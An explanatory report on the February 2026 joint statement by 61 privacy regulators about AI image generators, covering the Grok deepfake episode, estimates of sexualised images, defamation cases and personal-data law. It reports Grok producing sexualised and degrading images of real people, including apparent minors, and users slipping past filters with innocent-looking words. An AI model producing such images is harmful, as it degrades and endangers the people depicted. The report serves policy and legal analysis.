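# What privacy regulators expect of AI image and video generators: the joint statement of February 2026

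## What did 61 privacy regulators say about AI-generated images, and why?

The *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026) (the Statement) is a declaration that 61 privacy regulators issued on 23 February 2026. It concerns software that turns a written instruction or an existing photograph into a realistic picture or video of a real person. The regulators ask organisations that build or use such software to guard against misuse, be open about what the systems can do, remove harmful images on request, and give children extra protection. The document has two pages of text and seven pages of names. The February date appears in the text and in the announcement by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), *International Data Protection Authorities issue joint statement on privacy risks* (2026), though some commentary dates the Statement to March 2026,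 when much of that commentary appeared.

The signatories are data protection authorities, public bodies that supervise compliance with privacy law. Examples are Britain's ICO, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) and Canada's Office of the Privacy Commissioner (OPC). These authorities hear complaints, investigate companies and publish guidance, and many can impose fines.

Their subject is personal data, which the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, used that definition in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) to explain why the law covers footage from a camera in a pair of glasses. Canadian law uses the term "personal information", meaning information about an identifiable individual. Neither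 definition requires the information to be secret, so a holiday photograph that its owner has posted publicly still counts. The GDPR places most of its duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how personal data is processed. Image generators also involve the depicted person, whose likeness appears in the picture and who may never have used the service that produced it.

### The network behind the Statement

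Privacy regulators have met internationally since 1979. Their forum took its present name, the Global Privacy Assembly, in 2019, according to *Global Privacy Assembly (GPA)*, by Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD. More than 130 authorities belong to it, according to the Assembly's *Participation in the Assembly*. The Assembly's *GPA Newsletter* (2026) lists Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, as its chair. The Assembly does not make law, but its members compare practices, meet once a year and adopt resolutions. At the November 2026 meeting they adopted resolutions on subjects including AI in education, agentic AI, privacy-enhancing technologies and money laundering. The list in *AI and Education*, by the French authority, the CNIL, does not include generated imagery. Unlike a resolution, which is an act of the Assembly, the Statement commits only the authorities that signed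 it.

The Assembly's International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group coordinated the text. Members made the group permanent after their 2019 conference in Tirana and asked it to discuss current enforcement problems, especially investigations of multinational companies. Much of this happens in closed sessions on cross-border cases, which covered TikTok and ChatGPT in 2022–23, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group Report* (2025). The authorities of Canada, Colombia, Guernsey, Hong Kong and Norway share the chair, and all five signed the Statement. The group cannot issue fines or orders, but its members run investigations, and its involvement suggests that the regulators saw generated images as an enforcement problem from the start, not only as a matter for guidance.

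### Grok, from August 2024 to January 2026

The regulators had a recent example in Grok, a chatbot developed by the American company xAI. People can use Grok through a feature inside the social network X, which xAI's sister company X Corp. operates, through the @Grok account, which replies to users in ordinary threads on X, or through a separate app and website. A picture that @Grok produces in a public thread is immediately public, while one made through the other two routes stays private until the user shares a link.

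The fullest official chronology comes from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a ruling of 11 June 2026 (the Canadian Grok findings). Grok gained image generation in August 2024, at first with another company's model. xAI switched to its own model, Aurora, that December. In March 2025 it let users request pictures from the @Grok account, and about a month later it let them request edits to existing ones. In July 2025 it replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving faces when editing photographs. By that summer, someone with an X account could have Grok alter a stranger's photograph while keeping the face intact, and the result would appear in public.

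On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI introduced an "Edit Image" button on pictures on X, including other people's pictures. Clicking it took users to the Grok website, where they could have the picture edited and then download the result or post it on X. Within days, users were making sexualised deepfakes of real people, including children. (A deepfake is a realistic image, video or sound recording, made or altered by AI, that shows a person doing or saying something they did not.) The companies told the OPC that "adversarial users" had got round the safeguards by using innocent-looking words such as "paint" and "floss".

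X Corp. started its crisis protocol on 28 December, the same day an apology appeared on the @Grok account for a picture of two young girls in sexualised clothing. The first technical restrictions came eleven days later, on 8 January 2026. xAI stopped @Grok from answering prompts that would produce sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, and together with X Corp. it limited the account's image generation to paid subscribers. On 14 January it extended the block on sexualised deepfakes to the other two routes. One campaign group estimates that Grok generated millions of sexualised images between 28 December and 8 January.

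The button was probably only part of the cause. According to the OPC, most of the trouble occurred on X itself, through the @Grok account. That account had offered editing since the spring, while the button sent people to the website. The OPC still linked the greater harm to the button's arrival, and the timing supports this. Either way, xAI had released the features that made the harm possible one by one over more than a year.

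Canada's commissioner opened an investigation on 15 January, and the Statement followed less than six weeks later. It doesn't name X or Grok, and refers only to recent developments, "particularly AI image and video generation integrated into widely accessible social media platforms". The trade publication Biometric Update, in *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes*, took the whole text to be aimed at X, which is a fair reading given the timing and the phrase about social media. The general wording is still useful because it applies the expectations to every organisation with a comparable tool, including those that had not yet been in the news.

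### The text, part by part

The signatories are concerned about AI systems that generate realistic images and videos of identifiable individuals "without their knowledge and consent", though they grant that AI can bring real benefits. They name three kinds of worrying output: non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), defamatory depictions, and "other harmful content featuring real individuals". NCII means sexual or intimate images of a person, real or generated, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. The signatories are particularly concerned about children and other vulnerable groups, who could face harms such as cyber-bullying and exploitation.

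The Statement's opening uses the phrase "knowledge and consent", but the EDPB wrote "knowledge or consent" in its news item on the signing, *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*. The Statement's wording could leave out a person who knows that a classmate is making pictures of them but has never agreed to it. The signatories are very unlikely to have meant that, so "or" is the safer reading.

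The regulators then remind organisations that they must develop and use these systems in accordance with the law that already applies, "including data protection and privacy rules". This is legally the most important sentence in the document, because everything enforceable comes from those existing laws. The regulators' position is that the law already covers image generators, without the need for new legislation to fill a gap.

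The signatories note in one sentence that creating NCII can be a criminal offence in many jurisdictions. Because they refer to creation, the warning covers a picture that its maker never shows to anyone. "Can" and "many" allow for countries where only distribution is a crime, or where the law doesn't address generated pictures.

Then come the four principles. The word "including" introduces them, so the list is open and a regulator may expect more.

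Organisations should first have "robust safeguards" against the misuse of personal information and the generation of non-consensual intimate images and other harmful material, particularly where the picture shows a child. This covers both the photograph that goes into the generator and the image that comes out.

The signatories list four subjects under transparency: what the system can do, what safeguards it has, which uses are acceptable, and what happens to people who misuse it. They do not say who this information is for. Most of it is relevant to users, but a depicted person who has never opened the app would need different information, starting with where to complain.

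On removal, the signatories want people to have an "effective and accessible" way of asking for harmful content that involves their personal information to be taken down, and they want organisations to respond rapidly. This applies to individuals in general, whether or not they have an account. Removal is a remedy after the event, because somebody has to find the picture before they can ask for it to be taken down. The picture also has to be harmful, so this principle doesn't cover a fake that is unwanted but harmless.

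The signatories want stronger safeguards for children than for adults. They also want clear, age-appropriate information for children, parents, guardians and educators.

After the principles, the regulators describe their own plans in more cautious terms. They "aim to share information" on their approaches, which can include enforcement, policy and education, as appropriate and so far as applicable laws allow. The statement announces no joint investigation or common timetable. The qualification about applicable laws matters because national rules can limit what a regulator may tell a colleague abroad about an open case.

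The regulators end by calling on organisations to engage proactively with them, implement robust safeguards "from the outset", and make sure that technical progress does not come at the expense of privacy, dignity, safety and other fundamental rights. The phrase "from the outset" is pointed given the Grok chronology, because xAI launched its image tools with some safeguards but added the ones that mattered most here only after the harm was public.

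### What the text leaves open

The Statement has little detail that a compliance officer could turn into a checklist. It sets no deadline for overall compliance or for individual removal requests, so "rapidly" could mean an hour or a fortnight. It sets no technical standard for which filters to use, how to test them, or what failure rate a regulator would tolerate. It defines none of its main terms, including "harmful", "realistic" and "robust", and mentions no penalties.

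The statement also addresses organisations "developing and using" these systems as one group, although their powers differ. A developer, which builds a generator, can retrain the model or change what it refuses. A deployer uses a generator or offers it to the public within its own service, and one that runs a social network can remove posts and suspend accounts. In the Grok case, the developer and deployer were separate companies with separate policies, and the four principles don't specify what each owes to a depicted person. The text contains almost nothing about the individual who types the prompt, apart from the reference to the consequences of misuse.

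The Statement is not legally binding, because no legislature adopted it and it is not a treaty. The signatories acknowledge that "specific legal requirements vary by jurisdiction" and say the principles "should guide" organisations. To act against a company, a regulator has to prove a breach of a statute, such as the GDPR in the EU or Canada's Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), the basis for the Canadian Grok findings. But the Statement does put companies on notice, so one that releases an image generator after February 2026 will find it harder to tell a regulator that nobody foresaw this kind of misuse. Such a company can also expect questions under the same four headings in many countries.

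### Who signed, and who did not

The signatories include national authorities from across Europe, from six African countries (Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius and Nigeria), from most of the larger South American countries, and from South Korea, Singapore, the Philippines, Israel and New Zealand. Twelve signatories work below the national level, including four Canadian provincial commissioners, two Mexican state institutes and the regulators of the financial centres in Abu Dhabi and Dubai. Two are European Union bodies, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees and advises the EU's own institutions.

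However, the Assembly has more than 130 members, and 61 is less than half of that. No American body signed, which GRIP's *Global data regulators raise privacy concerns over AI-generated imagery* pointed out because some of the biggest AI firms are based in the United States. Lack of membership does not seem to have been the reason. JD Supra reported that California's privacy agency became the Assembly's second voting member from the United States, after the Federal Trade Commission, when it was admitted at the annual meeting in Istanbul. The home regulators of xAI and X Corp. therefore took no part, but regulators elsewhere can still act against American companies that serve people in their territory.

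Japan is missing as well, and so is India, whose information technology ministry the Global Privacy Assembly listed as an observer, not a member. The absence of Spain's national agency and Australia's federal office is more surprising, because both signed an earlier statement from the same working group. Regional authorities from both countries signed this one, including the Basque and Catalan authorities and Queensland's commissioners. Spain's agency is partly represented through its seat on the EDPB, whose chair, Anu Talus, signed on the Board's behalf. Only 13 of the 27 EU countries have a national authority on the list in its own name. Australia's federal regulator has no such indirect representation. A missing signature is weak evidence of disagreement, since an authority may have lacked the time or internal clearance to sign.

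### The precedent: data scraping, 2023 and 2024

That earlier statement is the best available guide to what such a text can achieve. It dealt with data scraping, the automated copying of information from websites. Twelve members signed it in August 2023, after one of the working group's closed sessions. Its central point was that privacy law in most countries still covers personal information that anyone can view online. The signatories told social media companies to protect their users' pages against unlawful scraping and listed specific controls for doing so.

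They then sent the text to the owners of YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, LinkedIn, Weibo and X, and invited each to explain how it complied. Over the following months, several of the companies talked to the regulators in writing and in online meetings. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Global privacy authorities issue follow-up joint statement on data scraping* (2024) describes the exchange as constructive. An industry alliance against scraping also took part, as did a commercial scraping company that wanted to present its own practices.

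The outcome was a second, longer text, *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy*, which the Canadian office published in October 2024 with 16 signatories. The companies had generally confirmed that they used many of the measures on the 2023 list. They capped the number of profiles an account could visit in an hour or a day, watched how aggressively new accounts searched for other users, blocked suspicious internet addresses and sent legal letters to scrapers. They also described techniques not on the list, such as giving accounts random web addresses that a program cannot guess.

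After learning this, the regulators set stricter expectations. They wrote that small firms have the same obligation as large ones and can meet it with cheaper tools. Platforms that require outside parties by contract to obey the law must also check that they do, and act when they don't. Companies that train AI models on scraped data, or on data from their own platforms, must comply with privacy law. Inadequate safeguards could lead to enforcement.

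The signatories considered it a success to have got this far "without the need for formal, resource-intensive enforcement action". They have a good case that the process worked, since it turned a general appeal into a detailed set of expectations in fourteen months and used few resources. The evidence that companies changed their behaviour is much weaker. It consists of the companies' own descriptions, which do not separate measures they adopted because of the 2023 statement from measures they already had, and it includes no figures on whether scraping declined. The signatories conceded that no measure can stop all scraping, because a careful scraper working at low volume looks much like an ordinary user.

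The 2026 Statement sets out four broad principles and a general request to engage, whereas the first scraping statement, in 2023, had named recipients, a list of concrete controls and an invitation to reply. The 2026 text is probably broad because 61 authorities, each with its own powers, had to agree on it within weeks. But it has five times as many signatories as the 2023 statement, and at least one of them had a formal investigation into X Corp. and xAI under way on the day it signed. X Corp. was also among the companies that received the regulators' letter in 2023.

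## Which harms does the statement name, and how common are they?

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is far better documented than the other harms the signatories list, and most of the evidence concerns Grok. Researchers estimate that the @Grok account posted between 1.8 and 3 million sexualised pictures in about ten days, but nobody has established how many showed a real person who had not consented. The evidence for defamatory depictions and the remaining harms is mainly court cases and individual examples.

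### The harms on the list

The meaning of "intimate" is debatable. Many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear, not naked. The European non-profit AI Forensics, which audits online platforms, argues that legal definitions limited to "sexually explicit" images are too narrow. Its *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) gives as one example a generated image that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. The signatories avoid most of this problem because a picture that doesn't qualify as NCII can still count as "other harmful content". The definition matters more in criminal law, and it matters a great deal when counting intimate images.

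"Other harmful content" can also include impersonation, in which pictures can do damage without being intimate or defamatory. Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2026) describes an English case, *Davies v Weston*, in which the defendant ran fake social media accounts for four years using the claimant's photographs and, later, AI-generated images. Through these accounts, the defendant gained a large following and had romantic conversations with strangers. The claimant sued for harassment, misuse of private information and breach of data protection law.

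The cyber-bullying that worries the signatories can be non-sexual. In *Grok Unleashed*, a study for AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) found that users replied to a teenager's picture by asking Grok to put her in an SS uniform or turn her into an orc with Down syndrome, and Grok did both. Exploitation, the signatories' other example, includes sexual abuse and blackmail. They don't say which groups besides children they consider vulnerable, though Canada's commissioner later said the Grok pictures particularly targeted women and children.

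Near the end of the Statement, the regulators refer to the "non-consensual generation" of intimate, defamatory or otherwise harmful content. Read strictly, that phrase would leave out a picture that someone agreed to have made but did not agree to have published. The opening part has no such limit, and the regulators probably did not intend one.

The statement lists video alongside still images as a medium, not as a separate harm. Video can make each of the named harms worse, because a still image can show a person undressed or in tears, for example, but a video can show them doing something and, with a cloned voice, saying something. Grok's own website produced videos as well as stills, and AI Forensics describes the material there as vastly more explicit than what @Grok posted on X. The statement doesn't mention sound on its own, so it doesn't cover a cloned voice on the telephone, although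 privacy law can still cover a recognisable voice.

Fraud and election deception are missing from the list. A fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment would fit under "other harmful content featuring real individuals", but the main victim is the viewer who loses money, just as the main victim of a fake speech is the voter who believes it. This may be why privacy regulators left both out, since other authorities usually deal with fraud and elections. The risk is real, though. Bouchaud identified more than 350 public figures in Grok's pictures, about a third of them political, and saw no apparent guardrails against using such pictures for propaganda.

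### How many pictures did Grok make?

Three groups measured what @Grok was posting around the new year: a New York Times team, in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026); the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that researches online hate; and AI Forensics, in Bouchaud's study.

| Who counted | Period | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
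|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in "minimal attire" | 53%, with no estimate of a total |

The Times team got its total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. @Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in those nine days, against 311,762 in the nine days before. The journalists ran two AI models over the images from 1 to 7 January, one to find women and the other to identify sexual images, and then checked a selection by hand. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. That publicity and the "Edit Image" button xAI had added a week earlier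 probably both contributed to the surge.

CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok had posted publicly. With the help of an AI tool, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children, according to the table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It then applied those shares to all 4.6 million, so each sampled image represented about 230 on X. The sample is large enough that chance has little effect on the estimate of 3 million sexualised images. The estimate of 23,338 images of children is less certain because it is based on only 101 images, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes by the AI tool would add to that uncertainty.

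CCDH defined "sexualised" broadly. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the definition covered photorealistic pictures of people in sexual positions or situations, pictures showing sexual fluids, and pictures of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. On a literal reading, it would include Musk's bikini picture. For Bouchaud's "minimal attire" measure, a Google AI model judged the clothing in each image, and a manual check of 100 images supported the result.

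Bouchaud also found that 2% of the images, or about 400, showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. That figure includes everyone who looked that young, however they were dressed. Bouchaud checked those images by hand and found that 30 showed girls or young women in minimal attire.

The Times figure of 1.8 million is lower than CCDH's 3 million mostly because the Times counted only images of women. According to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH's total included almost two million images of women, which is close to the Times figure. CCDH also covered two more days, but these added only about 0.2 million images to the pool it sampled from.

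A more serious limitation is that none of the three measured consent. CCDH did not look at the prompts, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of people who don't exist. Bouchaud's separate collection of 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok provides some indirect evidence. At least a quarter asked for an image. Almost all the posts were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. This suggests that altering other people's pictures was common, but the 97.5% also includes users who were only asking Grok a question. The number of non-consensual images on X was therefore probably below 3 million, by an unknown amount.

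However, all three groups looked only at public posts. People could also make images privately through Grok's app and website, and xAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) that it had no reliable way to count the harmful ones made there. One woman suing xAI alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor. Those images never appeared on X, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), so no count of public posts would have included them.

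X Corp. gave the OPC a much smaller number, saying that by 6 March 2026 it had removed 126 posts containing NCII or sexual imagery of children after reports from users in Canada. That count depends on users noticing and reporting images, so it is a poor guide to how many existed. The OPC took no position on the total, which it did not need to know to find a breach of the law. It concluded only that such images were present, which the companies did not deny.

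The surge on X was short. By 13 and 14 January, the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics.

### Beyond Grok

Sexual deepfakes were common before Grok made the problem unusually visible. According to academic research cited by Conger and colleagues, the forum Mr. Deepfakes hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. It closed in 2025. Grok's output was far larger, though a picture of someone in a bikini is not equivalent to a pornographic video.

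The targets are often private individuals. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studies a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users request sexual images of particular people and others make them. Much of this is nudification, the use of AI to turn a picture of a clothed person into a realistic nude or sexual one. The researchers found that the problem extends far beyond celebrities. Bouchaud's Grok sample supports this, since only 6% of those images showed a public figure whom the AI model could identify.

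Politicians are easier to study because their names are public. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) used Google to search for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, "celebrity leaks" or voyeuristic pictures. They ran the searches between 26 and 30 September 2026 and reported that 50 members, 46 women and four men, were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. The 46 women make up about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

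The confirmed cases are far fewer. For eight members, all women, the team found manipulated sexual imagery that was live on a site. That is about 3% of the women. The other categories show exposure of a different kind, and one member can fall into several of them:

- 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification tool beside the person's biography, portrait or social media accounts.
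- 11 had an active page in their name, a request for images on a forum, or source pictures ready for use.
- 37 had search results that led to nothing the team could find. The content may have disappeared, or may never have existed.
- 26 had search results from websites that the authorities had since taken down.

The figure of 50 is therefore a reasonable measure of how many members these sites have targeted or used to attract visitors, but not of how many have a deepfake online. The count of eight could be too low, because the team could find only what Google had indexed on the chosen sites and would have missed pictures in private chats or on pages that didn't name the member.

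### When a picture is defamatory

A defamatory depiction is a false one that damages somebody's reputation. In the United States, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, the person suing usually has to prove that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to at least one other person, was at fault, and harmed their reputation. When a private individual sues, fault usually means carelessness. A public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. English law also requires serious harm to reputation, a threshold that Griffin Law's *Deepfakes and Defamation* applies to deepfakes.

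A picture contains no sentence that a court can test, so the claimant has to explain what viewers would take it to mean. One example is a class action filed against xAI in California on 23 January 2026. The lead plaintiff had posted a photograph of herself fully clothed, and the next day she found that Grok had publicly posted a version of her in a revealing bikini, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy*. In the *Class Action Complaint* (2026), her lawyers argue that such pictures gave the false impression that somebody had really photographed the women that way and that the women had consented. By about August there were four plaintiffs, and xAI was trying to pause the case and move it to Texas.

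A visible "AI-generated" label makes a defamation claim harder, because a viewer who knows that a scene is invented is less likely to take it as fact. The closest ruling, *Walters v. OpenAI*, concerns text. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT could be wrong, and the journalist had the real court document and realised within about ninety minutes that the answer was untrue. The claim would have failed anyway, because the court also found no proof of fault and no recoverable damages (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

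The ruling is only a partial guide to labelled pictures. Someone scrolling through a social network usually has no original to compare with the image, and a label can disappear when another user crops or reposts it. When @Grok answers a public request to put a woman in a bikini, anyone who reads the thread can tell that the result is fake even without a label, but someone who later sees the picture on another site may not. A label also does little for someone whose complaint is humiliation, because an intimate fake can be degrading even when every viewer knows it is fake.

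For this reason, a legal claim designed for deepfakes can be more useful than a defamation claim. In December 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the blogger Milagro Cooper liable to the rapper Megan Thee Stallion for defamation, intentional infliction of emotional distress and promotion of an altered sexual depiction (Law360, *Fla. Jury Rules In Favor Of Megan Thee Stallion Over Deepfake*, 2025). According to the lawsuit, Cooper liked a deepfake video of the rapper on X and urged followers to watch it. The jury awarded $75,000, including $50,000 for promoting the altered depiction (ABA Journal, *If you can't shake it off, demand it be taken off*). The defamation claim also included accusations that the rapper had lied in court, so the verdict doesn't establish that the video alone was defamatory.

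Good Morning America (2025) reported that the judge then set aside the defamation verdict because the jury had treated Cooper as a media defendant and the rapper had not given the advance notice that Florida law requires in such cases. The judge reinstated the verdict in May 2026 after deciding that Cooper was not entitled to that notice. Cooper has appealed.

False depictions need not be sexual. In January 2026 the White House posted an altered photograph of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer in Minnesota. The alteration replaced her neutral expression with tears, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* noted that the altered image was realistic and had no watermark. Her lawyer called it defamation. The picture was plainly false, but a court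 would also have to decide whether it harmed her reputation, and many people would think no less of someone for crying during an arrest.

Courts normally handle defamation because it requires a judgment about meaning, truth, fault and free speech, and because the usual remedy is compensation, though in some countries it can also lead to criminal proceedings. A court can also help a claimant find out whom to sue. In June 2026 the Irish broadcaster Graham Norton won a US court order requiring Meta to reveal who ran a Facebook page with deepfake images of him, according to the OECD's *Graham Norton Wins US Court Order Against Meta Over Harmful AI Deepfakes* (2026).

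Privacy regulators can assess the same picture on different grounds. The GDPR requires organisations to process personal data fairly and keep it accurate, and neither principle requires proof of damage to reputation. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) notes that fairness was among the UK regulator's concerns when it opened its Grok investigation. If a European organisation had published a picture like the one of Levy Armstrong as news, the invented tears could make it inaccurate whatever viewers thought of her. Accuracy depends on the purpose for which the picture is used, so an obvious and clearly labelled satire would raise a different question. A regulator can order an organisation to change what it does, but under the GDPR the depicted person has to go to court for compensation.

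### Effects on the people depicted

The evidence about victims is less precise than the image counts. The OPC found that making and publishing sexualised deepfakes creates a real risk of significant reputational, psychological or financial harm. Its examples of financial harm were losing a job opportunity and sextortion (blackmail with intimate images). This legal finding about risk does not show how many victims suffer each effect.

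The one figure for women in politics comes from research by the German organisation HateAid, cited by Shultz and colleagues, which found that 22% of those affected by digital violence had considered leaving political work completely. Digital violence also includes threats and harassment, so the figure does not isolate the effect of deepfakes, and some who considered leaving may have stayed. But it suggests that the damage can extend beyond the individual and affect who is willing to hold public office.

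The plaintiffs in the California case say they suffered severe emotional distress, harassment and damage to their reputations. No court had ruled on those claims by August 2026. On 30 July, the judge let the plaintiffs keep their names secret because their fears of harm and retaliation were reasonable (Kim, 2026, *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). Similar fears may keep other victims from complaining, which would make the number of complaints a poor guide to the number of people harmed.

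## Is a fabricated picture of a real person personal data?

A fabricated picture of a real person is usually personal data, as long as somebody can tell who is in it. Neither EU nor Canadian law requires information to be true before it counts as personal data. This matters because the Statement's signatories could do much less about a fake nude under their own laws if it were not personal data. The doubtful cases are faces that resemble someone by accident or hardly at all, and the generator itself.

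### Why the picture need not be true

Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, a person can be identifiable directly, for example by name, or indirectly, through physical features or details of their social or economic life. A recognisable face is enough to make someone identifiable. To count as personal data, the information must also relate to that person, which is less obvious when the scene is invented.

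The leading case is *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, failed the same exam four times and then asked the professional body for all the personal data it held on him. It sent 17 documents but withheld his exam script, and the Irish regulator took the view that scripts are not generally personal data. Ireland's Supreme Court referred the dispute to the CJEU, which sided with Nowak. The judges held that "any information" in the definition of personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as facts, and that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. The examiner's comments were therefore Nowak's personal data, although they recorded somebody else's view of him.

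An examiner can misjudge a candidate, but the court's reasoning does not depend on the comments being right. European regulators had gone further ten years earlier, in their 2007 opinion on the concept of personal data. According to a summary in *Personal data*, by the EU research project PANELFIT, the opinion covers subjective information too, and information need not be true or proven to qualify. The GDPR supports this reading because it gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, which would be useless if false information fell outside the definition.

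A deepfake usually has all three of the links to a person described in *Nowak*, though one is enough. Its content includes the depicted person's face, the user's purpose is normally to get a picture of that particular person, and its effects fall on the person depicted.

There is a respectable argument that such a picture is not personal data. The examiner in Nowak was assessing something the candidate had really written, whereas a user who asks to see a stranger in a bikini is not assessing anything, and the body shown is not a real person's. On this view, the picture is fiction that uses a real person's face. Oddly, though, this argument would give people less protection the more completely a picture misrepresented them.

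The CJEU (2025) came closer to deepfakes in *Russmedia*, a Romanian case about an online classified advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The court treated the advertisement as her personal data even though its main claim was untrue. However, the photographs and number were genuine, so the ruling does not directly cover a wholly generated image.

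In the Canadian Grok findings, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada held that personal information includes a generated image of an identifiable individual, whether or not the scene is real. Because a deepfake "appears to be about a specific individual", it is that individual's information even when it is inaccurate. This is a regulator's interpretation, not a court's, and X Corp. and xAI disagreed with the office's conclusions. But in the arguments on consent that the office recorded, the companies said that users were responsible for the pictures, which doesn't address whether the pictures are personal information.

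### Whose ability to identify the person counts

A company that runs a generator may not know who is in a picture, because a user can upload a photograph without a name and the software can edit it without any employee seeing it. A 2025 judgment about a failed Spanish bank partly determines whether the edited picture is personal data for the company.

After authorities took over Banco Popular in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited the former shareholders and creditors to comment on possible compensation. It replaced their names with codes, a technique called pseudonymisation, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The EDPS, which oversees data protection in EU bodies, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte might receive their data. The SRB argued that the comments were not personal data in Deloitte's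 hands, because Deloitte did not have the key to the codes.

In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the CJEU held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. If a recipient really cannot identify the people concerned, the data may not be personal for that recipient. However, the Single Resolution Board (SRB) could identify them and had to inform them when it collected their comments, so for that duty, whether the data were personal depended on the SRB's own position.

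The judgment gives AI companies only limited room to argue that they hold no personal data because they never learn anyone's name. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify them, taking into account the cost, time and available technology. The CJEU recalled an earlier case about a press release that described someone without naming them, in which it had examined whether readers could identify the person using information on the internet. It also confirmed that when a holder passes impersonal data to people who can identify the person concerned, the data can become personal for those people and, indirectly, for the holder.

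When @Grok posted an altered photograph under a woman's own post, anyone could identify her from her account name in the thread. Grok's private app is a less obvious case, but a user who uploads a classmate's photograph knows who she is, and the company returns the finished picture to that user. On the court's reasoning, the picture should therefore be personal data for the company as well. The company would have its strongest argument that a picture is not personal data if it showed an unknown passer-by whose name neither the company nor the user could find out without disproportionate effort. Reverse image search makes such cases less common.

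### Hard cases

A face that belongs to nobody is not personal data, however realistic it looks. Canada's forum of digital regulators counts realistic pictures of fictional people as deepfakes, but the privacy commissioner's finding covers only pictures of real people. This changes if someone puts a real person's name beside the invented face, for example on a fake dating profile, because the profile then contains claims about that person. It also changes if the generator has reproduced a real person's face from its training pictures.

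Accidental lookalikes are the most difficult case. Some invented faces will resemble a living person whom neither the user nor the developer has heard of. The picture does not come from that person, and nobody made it to show them, so only its effect could link it to them. If colleagues mistake it for a real photograph of that person, it could harm them as much as a deliberate fake would.

Yet a test that relies on effects alone has no obvious limit. Purtova (2018) warned in *The law of everything* that the broad definition could soon make almost any information personal data, because most information in "smart" environments is likely to relate to someone in its purpose or effect. The CJEU partly answered this concern in *EDPS v SRB*, noting that the concept is "not unlimited" and that a duty to inform people cannot fall on an organisation that has no way to identify them. None of these judgments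 settles whether an accidental lookalike is personal data, but the most sensible reading is probably that it is not when the software makes it, and that it can become so once a caption names the person or the person complains.

A cartoon or an obvious parody is personal data if people recognise its target. A caricature is an opinion about someone in the form of a drawing, and *Nowak* covers opinions. The GDPR therefore reaches further here than the Statement, which deals only with realistic images. Being personal data does not make satire unlawful, since the law separately protects freedom of expression.

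A picture of a body without a face is personal data if other clues identify someone. A tattoo, a familiar bedroom, a username or a caption may be enough, but a generated torso with none of these is not personal data. Nudification software normally keeps the face and invents the body, which makes the whole picture information about the person. Cropping out the face later does little to prevent identification if the original photograph is still in the same thread.

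The GDPR does not protect the dead, though member states may make their own rules for them. The glossary in the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) defines personal data as information about "a living person". A deepfake of a dead actor is therefore usually a matter for other laws, but if it also shows his widow, it is her personal data.

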